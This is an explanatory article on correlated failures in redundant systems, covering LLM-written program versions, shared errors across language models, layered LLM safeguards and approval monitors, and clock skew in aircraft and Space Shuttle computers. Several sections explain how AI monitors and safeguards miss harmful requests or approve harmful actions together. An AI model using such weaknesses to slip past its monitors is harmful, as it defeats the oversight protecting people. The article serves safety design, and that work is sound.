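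In this experiment, using a better agent would have improved reliability more than voting. All 11 accepted programs from OpenAI Codex processed the million inputs without a failure. Nobody could have known that beforehand, and Ron and colleagues ran each configuration only once on a single problem, so a different agent might do best in another run.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered many more problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to 12 models, using five programming languages and three prompt styles, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. To measure the value of voting, they divided the actual improvement from voting by the improvement expected if failures were independent. The result was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five.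 With five programs, voting raised the share of problems solved correctly from 0.88 to 0.91. If failures had been independent, the share would have risen to roughly 0.95.

These programs are far less reliable than any used in aircraft, and the problems were chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for the models, so the figure of 0.44 should not be applied to a safety system. The shortfall can be much larger with more reliable programs. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, triples failed over 400 times as often as independence predicts.

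### When the specification is the common cause

Every version of a program depends on the same specification. If part of it is ambiguous, many programmers may choose the wrong meaning, and a vote among their programs will then confirm the error. Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors in their experiment can be traced to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis of the faults supports a narrower claim.

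Most of the failures involved two of the 15 launch conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the agents' programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. When the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is much larger than needed, and the programs reported that the points did not fit when they did. A clearly written specification does not prevent this mistake in geometry.

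Conditions 3 and 10 of the specification were ambiguous. A programmer could measure the angle formed by three points in two ways, which are equivalent in exact arithmetic. But the specification also requires every comparison to use limited precision, which makes the two methods give different answers near the threshold. Some programs written by a Gemini model were counted as failing only because they used one method and the researchers' reference program used the other.

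An ambiguous specification can harm a system in two ways. If most channels implement the wrong reading, they outvote those that implement the right one. If the channels are split between readings, a comparator may report a fault even though each channel has done what its specification appears to require. Making the channels more reliable would not prevent this kind of false trip.

The students' common faults in the 1986 experiment were misunderstandings of geometry and computer arithmetic. Knight and Leveson wrote that in their opinion none of these faults came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification, which they had already corrected with the help of an earlier experiment. Later researchers have sometimes blamed ambiguity for this result also, including Nogueira and colleagues, who list shared interpretations of ambiguous specifications among its causes.

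A specification can also be clear but wrong. Neither the 1986 experiment nor its repetition could detect such an error, because the reference program followed the same specification as the programs being tested. If the specification had described the wrong conditions for launching an interceptor, every program could have passed all one million tests.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

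Most AI channels answer a question, such as whether a command is safe, rather than write programs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They used two public collections of results, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

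When two models in the smaller group both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice would have produced a match a third of the time, since each question had three wrong answers. In the larger group, where most questions had ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the two models.

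Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after controlling for shared companies and architectures. They report that Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in more capable models using a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy. A plausible explanation is that better models have already learned to answer the easy questions, and the questions left over are hard or misleading for all of them.

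These figures are averages over questions that both models got wrong. They leave out how often one model was wrong while the other was right, so they do not give the correlation *r* for a pair of channels. Random guessing is also a lenient standard, because some wrong answers are tempting enough that two entirely separate models might both choose them.

The findings do, however, show a weakness in using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, and each marking model compared an answer with the one it would have given. It therefore approved wrong answers that it shared, and gave models less accurate than itself higher marks than they deserved. It also marked down more accurate models, because it counted their right answers as errors wherever its own answer was wrong. A monitor with this weakness would miss hazards when it shared the other model's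 error, and would trip falsely when only the monitor was wrong.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Companies often put several safeguards around a language model, expecting one to catch a harmful request that another misses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (August 2026) tested this expectation on seven safeguards, which form 21 pairs. One safeguard was a separate language model that classified requests and responses. Two read the protected model's internal activity. The others included a filter based on how probable the text was and an added instruction that encouraged the model to refuse.

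They argue that researchers have confused three quantities:

- whether the same harmful behaviours can get past each of two safeguards, when testers word the requests separately for each safeguard;
- whether two safeguards both miss exactly the same request;
- how many harmful requests get past all the safeguards when they work together.

The formula that combines two failure rates with a correlation works only with the quantity for identical requests. The first quantity cannot replace it because two safeguards might both let through instructions for the same crime, but each only in wordings that the other would have caught. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that they confused the two quantities in an earlier version of their paper.

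The first quantity required a baseline, the correlation that would appear without any safeguards. Some harmful behaviours are easier to obtain from a model than others, and this alone makes the results of any two tests similar. Repeated runs of the same test on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.620. No pair of safeguards measurably exceeded this baseline. Five of the 21 pairs had a higher correlation, but by no more than 0.026, and the typical uncertainty interval was 0.343 wide.

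This result means that the experiment could not distinguish a weakness shared by two safeguards from some behaviours being easy to obtain whichever safeguard is used, not that the safeguards were independent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how easy each behaviour was to obtain, 71% of the correlation disappeared among the pairs that did not include the classifying model. This explanation resembles Eckhardt and Lee's, with easily obtained behaviours in place of difficult inputs.

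On the same requests, four of the seven safeguards almost always let the protected model's own response through, so counting seven safeguards greatly overstated the protection for those requests. The results come from small, older open models, and the safeguards performed differently when the kind of test or the protected model changed, so the numbers may not apply to the systems large companies run today.

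The safeguards also behaved differently when combined. Based on separate tests, the full set was expected to refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. The separate tests also predicted too few missed hazards in every comparison precise enough to judge. This is probably because the safeguards ran in sequence and some altered the request, so later safeguards received text they had never received when tested alone. A designer who tests each safeguard only separately could underestimate both kinds of error.

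### What happens as the AI gets better

A monitor may catch a smaller share of an AI's failures as the AI improves. Suppose a driverless vehicle makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance, and its separate braking channel catches 90 of them. Further training of the driving AI then removes 85 of the errors the braking channel caught but only two of the ten it missed. The unchanged braking channel now catches five of the 13 remaining errors, so its success rate has fallen from 90% to 38%.

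The vehicle is still safer, because eight errors now get through instead of ten. But if its designers assumed the braking channel still caught 90% of errors, they would expect only 1.3 to get through. If training also introduced new errors that the braking channel cannot detect, the vehicle could become more dangerous even though the AI made fewer errors in total.

There is some evidence that shared errors remain as programs and models improve. In the UCLA experiment, the 82 faults found before acceptance included one identical pair, and the five found by later testing included another. Knight and Leveson also cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures. They suggest that people who design tests tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs. Kim and colleagues similarly found that more accurate models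 share more of their errors.

This evidence is indirect, since none of these researchers followed one monitor while the AI it watched improved, and the fault counts are tiny. Still, a monitor's success rate is measured with a particular version of the primary channel, and reusing the figure after an update without testing the two together again would be unwise.

### Which differences mattered

Using separate teams in separate locations did very little to prevent common faults. In the 1986 preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, which are on opposite sides of the United States.

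Using different programming languages did not help much either. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages. An agent that gets the geometry wrong can make the same mistake in Pascal, Python or Rust. Changing the agent had a small effect at most, since programs from different agents failed identically in 55% of these pairs, compared with 65% for programs from the same agent. Nogueira and colleagues also found that the language and the style of prompt mattered much less than the choice of model.

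Using different models did help. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 0.3 of the benefit that independence would have allowed, compared with the 0.43 and 0.44 that Nogueira and colleagues report overall. But coming from different companies is only weak evidence that models fail differently. In Kim and colleagues' larger group, coming from the same company raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. Models that shared neither still agreed on about 40% of their joint errors, three times as often as with random guessing.

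One possible explanation is that companies train their models on much of the same public text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI channels can share: training data, an ancestor model, training methods, tools and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Buying from two vendors changes the training methods and perhaps the ancestor model, but may leave the other four the same. A checker that uses a mathematical proof or a fixed rule differs more from a language model than another language model does, at least for the faults it can detect. This argument is based on how the systems are built, and Ghanem presents the claim that such AI channels fail together as an untested hypothesis.

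Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to measure useful difference without access to a model's training data. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with ordinary file-compression software. If two texts share many patterns, the software can compress them together into little more space than one of them needs alone. With C(x) as the compressed size of text x, and xy as the two texts joined, the distance between them is

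NCD(x, y) = ( C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)} ) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

The distance is near 0 for texts that share almost everything and near 1 for texts that share almost nothing. Two texts can seem close merely because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled each response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the scrambled versions could explain.

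They then compared these distances with the models' shared wrong answers on ten sets of test questions. They used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, which gives a stricter baseline than random guessing. Models that were further apart tended to share fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning. It was negative on all ten sets but clearly different from zero on only four. Differences in meaning alone had no clear connection with shared errors.

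The effect is modest but useful. The most distant pairs still agreed on errors more often than chance would predict, but their excess agreement was about half that of the closest pairs. Tieman and Markou compared existing models and did not build a system from them, so nobody yet knows whether choosing channels by this distance would make a real system safer.

Separate sources of information may matter more for independence than differences between the models. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, October 2026) found that monitors which shared an information source tended to give wrong approvals together. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) uses theory and simulation to explain the structure behind such failures. It counts the fewest underlying faults that could affect enough reviewers to get an action approved.

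Suppose three of five reviewers must agree before an agent deletes a database copy. If three of them read the same out-of-date status report, that report can be enough to get a harmful deletion approved. Replacing the three with models from three companies does not change this, and neither does adding more reviewers while still requiring three approvals. Three copies of one model that read separate sources can withstand one bad source if two of the three must agree, although a flaw in the model could still make all three fail. Two status services that read the same database count as one source.

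Ghanem proposes a direct test of whether two AI channels differ in a useful way. It divides the rate at which a checking model misses flaws made by the model it checks by the rate at which it misses flaws planted by somebody else. A ratio of one would indicate independence, and a higher ratio would mean that the checker is especially likely to miss the errors it is there to catch. The test works even when vendors disclose nothing about how they trained their models, but the planted flaws have to resemble those that occur in use.

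## Why do two healthy channels disagree when they run on different clocks?

Two healthy channels on different clocks disagree because they sample changing inputs at different moments. The difference between their readings is usually tiny, but a channel that reacts strongly to its inputs can amplify it until a comparator wrongly reports a fault. Separate clocks make the channels more independent, but the comparator then has to tolerate some disagreement between healthy channels.

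### How a comparator declares a fault

One of the best documented examples is the AFTI/F-16, an experimental fighter that the US Air Force, NASA and the US Navy flew in the early 1980s. The F-16 is unstable in pitch, so computers have to correct its movements constantly. The AFTI version had three identical computers, each running on its own clock. Earlier systems needed at least four channels to keep working normally after any two failures (Mackall, 1988, *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*). The AFTI/F-16's designers hoped to manage with three, so they had to avoid losing a healthy computer to a false trip.

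*Subharmonic Aliasing and Its Effects on the AFTI/F-16 Digital Flight Control System* (Thomas, 1987) describes in detail the seven steps the computers used to compare their data.

1. **Sampling.** Each computer reads its own copy of every main sensor, such as the one that measures the pilot's input to the stick.
2. **Exchange.** It sends its reading to the other two computers and picks up the latest readings they have sent.
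3. **Comparing the readings.** If the three readings differ by no more than 15% of full scale, which is the sensor's whole range, the computer averages them. If one reading is further from the others than that, the computer averages the other two.
4. **Computing.** The computer puts the average into its control law, the formula that turns the pilot's orders and the aircraft's motion into commands for the wing and tail surfaces.
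5. **Comparing the commands.** The computers exchange their commands and compare them, again with a tolerance of about 15%.
6. **Waiting.** One difference outside the tolerance does not count as a failure. A difference between sensor readings has to last for more than seven cycles of 15.625 ms each, or about 110 ms. The comparison of commands has similar counters.
7. **Declaring a failure.** The computer records the failure and stops using the sensor or command concerned. If several commands from one computer fail, the whole computer counts as failed.

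Each computer goes through these steps separately and treats the other two like remote sensors. Thomas points out that one computer can therefore disagree with the others about what has failed, or even which mode the system is in.

### Rate times skew times gain

Over a skew of a few milliseconds, an input changes at a nearly constant rate, so two channels' readings differ by about the rate of change multiplied by the skew. Each channel then turns its reading into an output. The gain is the amount by which the output changes for each unit of change in the input. The outputs therefore differ by roughly

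difference = rate of change × skew × gain.

If an input is moving fast enough to cross its full range in one second, a skew of 16 ms makes the two channels' readings differ by 1.6% of that range. A gain of 10 turns this into a 16% difference between their outputs. A comparator with a tolerance of 15% would signal a fault if the movement went on for long enough, although both channels had read the input correctly and calculated the right output for it.

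| Time for the input to cross its full range | Skew | Gain | Difference between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 16 ms | 1 | 1.6% |
| 1 second | 16 ms | 10 | 16% |
| 1 second | 4 ms | 10 | 4% |
| 0.1 seconds | 4 ms | 10 | 40% |
| 1 second | 0.01 ms | 10 | 0.01% |

The engineers of the AFTI/F-16 used the first half of this formula to decide how often to read the sensors. The fastest stick movement they expected would change the pilot's command from 0 to 9 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity) in a tenth of a second. With one reading per cycle, the computers' readings could have differed by 1.4 g, or almost 16% of full scale, which would have exceeded the tolerance before any gain was applied. To keep the difference below 5%, they needed a reading at least every 5 ms. They chose four readings per cycle, one every 3.9 ms, which limited the difference to about 0.35 g, or 3.9%.

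*AFTI/F-16 Digital Flight Control System Experience* (Mackall, 1983) describes false failures in ground tests. The computers read the sensors at different times, so each calculated a slightly different average. The control laws had high gains, especially in the more advanced modes, and they magnified these differences until the comparison of commands reported failures. The engineers reduced the gains, but fast manoeuvres still caused false failures. They then made the tolerance depend on how fast the input was changing, which fits the formula, since a faster input produces a larger harmless difference.

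Vibration is a severe test because it changes direction many times a second. One of the natural frequencies Thomas lists for the aircraft's structure is about 21 cycles per second. At that frequency, two readings taken 3.9 ms apart can differ by as much as 51% of the vibration's amplitude (its greatest distance from the middle position). With a gain of 10, a vibration with an amplitude of 3% of full scale could make two commands differ by, at most, just over 15%. When the engineers fired the aircraft's gun on the ground, the vibration made commands and whole channels fail, and they had to change the software before the aircraft could fly.

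The project's engineers had blamed some of these differences on slow, spurious signals that appear when a computer samples a fast vibration too rarely. Thomas argued that the fast vibration itself caused them. The formula supports him, because a slow signal changes little during the skew. His evidence came from simulations that left out the control laws and the aircraft's motion, so they show that vibration can produce large differences but not how often it did so in flight.

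### Why the skew keeps changing

Even clocks of the same design run at slightly different speeds. Suppose one channel's clock gains 50 microseconds on the other every second. If both channels run a 16 ms cycle, the skew grows from zero to a full cycle in a little over five minutes. The cycles then line up again, and the skew starts to grow again from zero. The same manoeuvre can therefore cause a false trip at one moment and no trip two minutes later, which is one reason ground tests missed faults in the AFTI/F-16.

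Designers can avoid many false trips by widening the tolerance, but the comparator will then miss more real faults. Thomas calls the tolerances on the AFTI/F-16 abnormally high. During testing, the engineers found that an error in air data, such as airspeed, could stay just below the 15% limit. The comparator missed the error, which then made whole channels fail. Waiting longer before declaring a fault has a similar drawback, because it gives a faulty computer more time to affect the aircraft.

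### Why switching between modes is worse

The formula assumes that both channels use the same control law. This is briefly untrue when the channels switch modes, and their outputs can then differ greatly even if their readings are almost identical.

Suppose two channels each double their input below a threshold of 5% of full scale and multiply it by ten above the threshold. The command then jumps from 10% to 50% of full scale at the threshold. If the input is rising, one channel may read it just before it crosses the threshold and the other just after. For the next cycle, their commands differ by about 40% of full scale. Reducing the skew makes such a disagreement shorter or rarer, but not smaller.

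A comparator that waits for more than seven cycles would ignore a one-cycle disagreement, but noise or small calibration errors can make the disagreement last much longer. Suppose the two channels' readings are 0.2% of full scale apart and the input is rising by 1% per second. The second channel will reach the threshold 0.2 seconds after the first, so the two will use different control laws for nearly 13 cycles. Slow inputs can therefore cause the longest disagreements at a switch, even though fast inputs cause the largest differences while both channels stay in the same mode.

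The channels may also keep disagreeing after both have switched. Many control laws add up small errors over time, so that a persistent error produces a stronger correction. If two channels start adding at different moments, their totals will differ, and each total affects its channel's later commands.

The AFTI/F-16 had eight main modes, for tasks such as landing, aerial gunnery and bombing. Most of them had submodes, which the computers switched between automatically. In flight, the computers sometimes switched at different times, and their commands then differed enough that the comparators declared failures.

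### Four control systems at NASA

*Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems* (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986) compared the AFTI/F-16 with three other experimental systems that NASA had flown at its Dryden research centre. At the time, engineers who favoured asynchronous channels expected them to withstand lightning, electromagnetic interference and battle damage better, while those who favoured synchronous channels said they were more reliable and cheaper to design and test.

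| System | Clocks | Data shared between channels | Problems in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFTI/F-16 | Asynchronous | Sensor readings and commands | Nine failures in 177.2 hours, seven of them from skew at mode switches |
| F-8 | Synchronous | Sensor readings, commands and status, through separate interface units | No software problem in about 1,750 hours, but four hardware-related channel faults |
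| REBUS, a backup on the F-8 | Asynchronous | None | None |
| HiMAT, a remotely piloted aircraft | Asynchronous | Very little | Three, including a landing with the wheels up |

The AFTI/F-16's nine failures amount to one every 20 flight hours. Each interrupted a mission or forced the pilot to return and land. Several delayed the next flight, and some led the engineers to restrict the aircraft's speed and altitude or remove a mode until they had corrected the software. But none made the aircraft switch to its simple analogue backup.

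In Mackall's 1983 account, which counts the failures differently, the computers detected 19 failures in 118 flights. One was real (a loose pin in the wiring), fifteen were false, and three had no known cause. Mackall attributes the false failures to design weaknesses associated with asynchronous operation. These weaknesses appeared when a particular skew coincided with conditions such as sensor noise. Some of the false failures could be reset, but others left the aircraft with fewer working channels than it should have had.

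The F-8 was a fighter that NASA converted to digital control in the 1970s. At fixed points in the program, each of its three computers sent a signal to the others and waited for theirs before all three started the next part together. The skew was typically less than 10 microseconds (0.01 ms), so an input crossing its full range in a second would have produced a difference of only 0.01%, even with a gain of 10. All three computers also used the same data, so a newer reading could not put one of them in a different mode from the others.

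Synchronization could also make a working computer count as failed, because a computer that did not send its signal in time was treated as failed even if its calculations were correct. In early tests, one channel occasionally lost synchronization, and sometimes all three failed to synchronize when the power came on. The engineers had placed the synchronization at a point in the program that the computers did not always reach at the same time, and they moved it before the aircraft flew. They also found several software faults on the ground or, later, in recorded flight data, so the F-8's clean record in flight does not mean its software had no faults.

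REBUS was an experimental backup for the F-8 and ran different software from the main system. Its three channels ran on separate clocks, like the AFTI/F-16's, but each used its own sensors and sent nothing to the others. The system compared their commands only at the actuators, the devices that move the aircraft's control surfaces. REBUS's control laws were simple and could do little more than bring the aircraft home. They therefore did little to magnify a small difference in timing and had few modes in which it could cause a disagreement. Regenie and colleagues found almost no variation in REBUS's skew, but they give no flight hours for it, and only two pilots evaluated it. Its perfect record is therefore much weaker evidence than the F-8's.

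HiMAT, a small aircraft that a pilot on the ground controlled by radio, had a different kind of timing problem. Its two onboard computers ran on separate clocks from each other and from the ground computer. On one flight, one of the aircraft's two radio decoders failed, which changed how the aircraft filtered incoming signals. The onboard computer then rejected the automatic sequence of commands for lowering the wheels. If the other decoder had failed, the filtering would have stayed the same, and the engineers might never have discovered the fault.

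Regenie and colleagues concluded that whether a system ran synchronously or asynchronously did not by itself determine how many problems it had. They considered complexity a major cause and thought a simple asynchronous system that shared little data might be easier to develop than a synchronous one of the same size. They also blamed the way engineers had developed the AFTI/F-16's control system separately from many of the systems connected to it.

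This conclusion is reasonable, but four aircraft systems are too few to separate the effects of timing from those of complexity. The comparison included no synchronous system as complex as the AFTI/F-16, and the F-8 flew for ten times as long with far fewer modes. The causes of the failures are more informative than their number. Seven of the nine required three conditions together: different clocks, control laws that changed or magnified small differences, and a comparator that required the results to match. The F-8 did not have different clocks. REBUS did, but it largely avoided the other two conditions, which is why asynchronous operation did it no apparent harm.

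### Flight CI202

In the AFTI/F-16, separate computers disagreed. The command and monitoring channels within a single Airbus computer can also disagree, and the same harmless event can then trip every computer in turn.

On 14 June 2020, China Airlines flight CI202, an Airbus A330 from Shanghai, landed with a tailwind on a wet runway at Songshan Airport in Taipei. All three of its primary flight computers shut down within seconds of touchdown. The plane had 87 people on board, according to the Aviation Safety Network. AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* reproduces the findings of the Taiwan Transportation Safety Board's investigation.

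At touchdown, the computers switched from the control law for steering in flight to the one for steering on the ground while the pilot was using the rudder pedals. In the first computer, the command and monitoring channels were far out of step, and their rudder orders differed by more than the comparator allowed. The computer shut itself off. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, but their channels were also far out of step, and each shut itself off in the same way. Technicians later examined the first computer and found no hardware fault.

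The three computers also controlled the equipment that helps the aircraft slow down:

- The ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. They need at least one working primary computer, and they retracted when the last one failed.
- The automatic brakes need at least two.
- The thrust reversers direct engine thrust forwards. They cannot open without an unlocking signal from either the first or the third computer.

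The pilots could still steer the aircraft, but they had only the manual brakes to stop it. They noticed that the automatic brakes were not working, and about ten seconds after touchdown the captain pressed the brake pedals fully. By then the aircraft had covered roughly 700 metres of runway. The first officer also braked a few seconds later, and the aircraft stopped 30 feet (about 9 metres) before the end. The investigators calculated that it should have stopped with 172 feet (about 52 metres) left, even without the three computers. They suggested that the tailwind, the state of the runway and the manual braking might explain the difference. They warned that with a longer landing or a more slippery runway, the aircraft could have run off the end even if the pilots had braked as hard as possible once they realized the automatic brakes had failed.

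Airbus found no earlier case of all three primary computers failing at touchdown, although A330s and A340s with the same type of electrical rudder had made 8.7 million flights and spent 44.3 million hours in the air. Aircraft could make millions of safe flights with this fault because it took an unusual coincidence to trigger it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two channels of each computer are badly out of step on one landing in a hundred, independently of the other computers. All three computers would then be out of step on one landing in a million, and only some of those landings would involve the right pedal movement at the right moment.

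The same example suggests that a single computer should trip far more often than all three do. Airbus's search covered only triple failures, so the published record doesn't show whether single computers had already shut down for this reason. If they had, each case might have looked like a minor fault that a backup handled correctly.

The second and third computers offered little protection because they shared the conditions that had stopped the first. They received the same pedal movements and changed control laws at the same touchdown. Only the timing skew inside each computer could differ, and it was high in all three on this landing. A directive from the European aviation regulator, EASA (2025), also attributes the failures to an unjustified trip of the comparator for rudder orders, and sets the minimum flight computer version accepted as serviceable.

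In the Byzantine Generals Problem, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described in 1982, several generals have to agree on a plan although some may be traitors who send different messages to different people. Dewi Daniels, a software safety engineer, argues in *A real-world Byzantine failure* (2021) that the incident on flight CI202 was an example, because the command and monitoring channels read different values for the same inputs. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) repeats the argument and adds that Lamport had published a solution with a mathematical proof.

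The comparison is helpful in one respect, since the channels did need to agree on their inputs before comparing their outputs. But they could disagree without any faulty part in the traitor's role. A sensor can send two channels different values at different moments, and each value can be correct when sent. An engineer who looked only for faulty parts that send conflicting messages could miss this cause.

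### When the computing time varies

Flight computers do nearly the same work in every cycle, so their skew comes mainly from their clocks. AI channels can have a second source of skew because their computing time may vary from one input to the next. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so longer answers take longer. A driverless vehicle's perception software may need more time when it tracks more objects or shares a processor with other programs.

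The age of an output is the time since the channel read the data on which it is based. Suppose two perception channels take a picture at the same moment. One always needs 50 ms to process it, while the other needs between 60 and 200 ms. If a comparator reads each output as soon as it is ready, the second arrives 10 to 150 ms after the first, even though the clocks agree. If it compares the latest output from each channel, the difference in age changes from one comparison to the next. Skew between the results therefore remains even when a shared clock removes the skew between the readings.

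The earlier formula still applies. If the vehicle is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second, the two channels' distance readings differ by 0.2 metres when their data differ in age by 10 ms, and by 3 metres when the data differ by 150 ms. A comparator with a tolerance of one metre would work well while the second channel was fast but trip falsely while it was slow. If its designers widened the tolerance to 3 metres, it might no longer detect that one channel had reported a pedestrian in the wrong lane.

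Turning makes the error larger for distant objects. If the vehicle turns at 30 degrees per second, it turns 4.5 degrees in 150 ms. This shifts the apparent position of an object 10 metres away by about 0.8 metres and one 40 metres away by about 3.1 metres. Distance has the same effect here as the gain in a flight control law. Two channels may therefore agree about nearby objects but disagree about distant ones, even though both measured correctly.

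If a channel takes longer when more people and vehicles are nearby, its outputs are oldest on crowded streets, where reliable information matters most. The comparator is then most likely to trip falsely where an unnecessary emergency stop could cause a collision.

Learned channels also make it harder to choose the tolerance. The engineers of the AFTI/F-16 wrote the control laws, so they knew the gains and could reduce them. A trained network's gain depends on the input, and developers usually have no reliable upper limit for it. A small change in a picture may have no effect on the output, or it may move an object's score across the threshold for reporting a pedestrian. Crossing that threshold resembles a mode switch, because one channel may output a command to brake while the other, using a picture taken a few milliseconds earlier, outputs a command to drive on. Designers can use recorded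 data to measure how often this happens, but they cannot calculate a safe tolerance from the skew alone.

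## How can a backup fail to join the system it backs up?

A backup can fail to join if its clock or its record of past events doesn't match the primary channel's. A single error at start-up can cause a mismatch that lasts as long as the system runs. Clocks that drift apart eventually line up again, but channels with different stored histories may keep disagreeing even when they receive identical data.

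### Five computers on the Space Shuttle

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned launch of the first Space Shuttle, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup flight software and could not. Garman (1981), then deputy chief of the spacecraft software division at NASA's Johnson Space Center, explains why in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*.

The Shuttle had five identical computers, four of which ran the primary software, written by IBM. A vote takes three computers, so NASA needed a fourth in case one failed. But a single serious software error could have stopped all four at once and left the crew with no control of the vehicle. In 1976, NASA decided to put a separate program, written mainly by Rockwell, on the fifth computer. The backup used the same requirements and programming language as IBM's software but a different operating system, the software that decides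 when each task runs.

The primary software was priority-driven, so the most important task always ran first. If the computer had too much to do, it delayed or skipped minor tasks and kept running. The backup gave each task a fixed slot in every cycle, which was easier to check but less flexible. Jenkins writes in *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle* that IBM and Rockwell argued over the two methods for two years.

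The difference mattered because, until it took over, the backup relied on the primary computers to request readings from the sensors. It picked up the replies from the shared data lines, which the engineers called listening, so it had to know when each reply was due. IBM's programmers therefore tied nearly all of the primary's repeated tasks to a common cycle counter and passed the count to the backup. They left out a few tasks because nothing required them to convert every one. One of the omitted tasks collected the commands that Mission Control sent up by radio.

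### How the primary came to run one cycle late

The error began with how the primary computers told the time. If each had read its own clock, they would have got slightly different times. When they were due to fire an explosive device on the first cycle after 3:00, for example, one might have read 2:59.999 and another 3:00.001, and they would have fired on different cycles. So they took the time from the first entry in the timer queue, a list of the times at which tasks were due to start. This entry was identical in all the computers, and because hundreds of tasks started every second, it was only slightly ahead of the real time.

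The first computer to start was an exception. The program let it read its clock if its queue was empty, as it should have been, since the computer had no tasks yet. Garman describes what went wrong next.

1. About two years before the flight, programmers added a shared routine for preparing the data lines to the start-up sequence. The routine contained a short delay, which put an entry in the timer queue. The first computer now used that entry instead of its clock, but the entry was so close to the real time that it caused no trouble.
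2. About a year later, programmers lengthened the delay slightly to prevent an overload elsewhere in the software. This moved the entry further into the future.
3. Some 30 hours before the planned launch, technicians switched on the first computer. It calculated a start time that would keep its cycles in step with the telemetry, the measurements that the Shuttle sends to the ground. The start time was still in the future, but it was earlier than the entry in the queue. Because the computer used that entry as the current time, it treated the start time as already past.
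4. The operating system moved the start back by one cycle. Garman compares this to an alarm clock set for a time that has already gone by, which rings 12 hours later.
5. Almost all processing in the four primary computers then ran one cycle late. The few tasks that did not depend on the cycle counter ran on time, which made them one cycle early compared with everything else.
6. When the backup started, it took its timing from the primary's cycle counter, so it was a cycle late as well. The replies carrying Mission Control's commands came one cycle before it expected them, and nothing came when it did expect them. It stopped listening to the data lines involved.

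Those lines belonged to two of the four groups that connected the computers to most of the guidance, navigation and flight control equipment, so the backup lacked far more than the commands from the ground.

The error was rare because it occurred only when the calculated start time fell in the narrow gap before the queue entry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the real time is 1,000 ms, the calculated start time is 1,002 ms and the entry in the queue is 1,003 ms. The start time appears to be 1 ms in the past, so the operating system moves it one 40 ms cycle later, to 1,042 ms. A calculated start time of 1,004 ms would have caused no error. With the longer delay, the chance of the error was 1 in 67 each time the first computer started.

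Jenkins writes that the primary computers began processing 40 ms too early. But in Garman's account, which is more detailed and closer to the events, only a few tasks were early, and only relative to the other tasks.

Once the primary computers had the wrong timing, they kept it, even when the crew changed which computers were in use. Garman calls this "latching". It was also reassuring, because a system that had started correctly could not develop the error in flight. Restarting the computers would correct the error, but technicians could not do that on Friday while the fully fuelled Shuttle depended on them. They restarted the computers that night, and the Shuttle flew on Sunday. An IBM analyst worked out the role of the timer queue about eight hours after the launch. Laboratory tests had missed the error partly because most simulations did not start the computers from scratch.

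### The rule that kept the backup out

NASA's engineers wanted to make sure that a failure of the primary software could not spread to the backup and stop all five computers. Humphrey and Price, in *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, describe the precautions:

- the backup sent no data to the primary computers;
- it accepted only a small amount of essential data from them;
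- it took a vote among the copies of that data from the four primary computers;
- it checked that the result of the vote was reasonable;
- it applied its own time limits to each group of sensor data.

The vote could not catch this error because all four primary computers took their timing from the one that had started first, so they agreed with one another while all running a cycle late. The timing check did detect a discrepancy. To protect itself from contamination, the backup was designed to ignore any line on which data came at an unexpected moment, and this rule kept it from joining the primary computers.

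The only data that was on time was the data that broke the rule. The backup could detect a disagreement about timing but could not determine which side was wrong. A separate time source would not have solved this, because if the backup had worked out the correct cycle from the telemetry, it would have accepted the commands from the ground and treated almost everything else as a cycle late.

The engineers made a similar mistake. For about an hour they assumed that the backup was at fault, because the primary had been running for almost 30 hours without any sign of trouble.

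Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, defends the backup, writing that it had detected a real timing error in the primary. He adds that later analysis showed the mission could have flown safely with the error. The backup would have skipped the badly timed data and corrected itself after a takeover. Garman also considered the error harmless to the flight, and 25 years later, in *STS-1 Failure to Sync*, he still called it benign apart from the delay.

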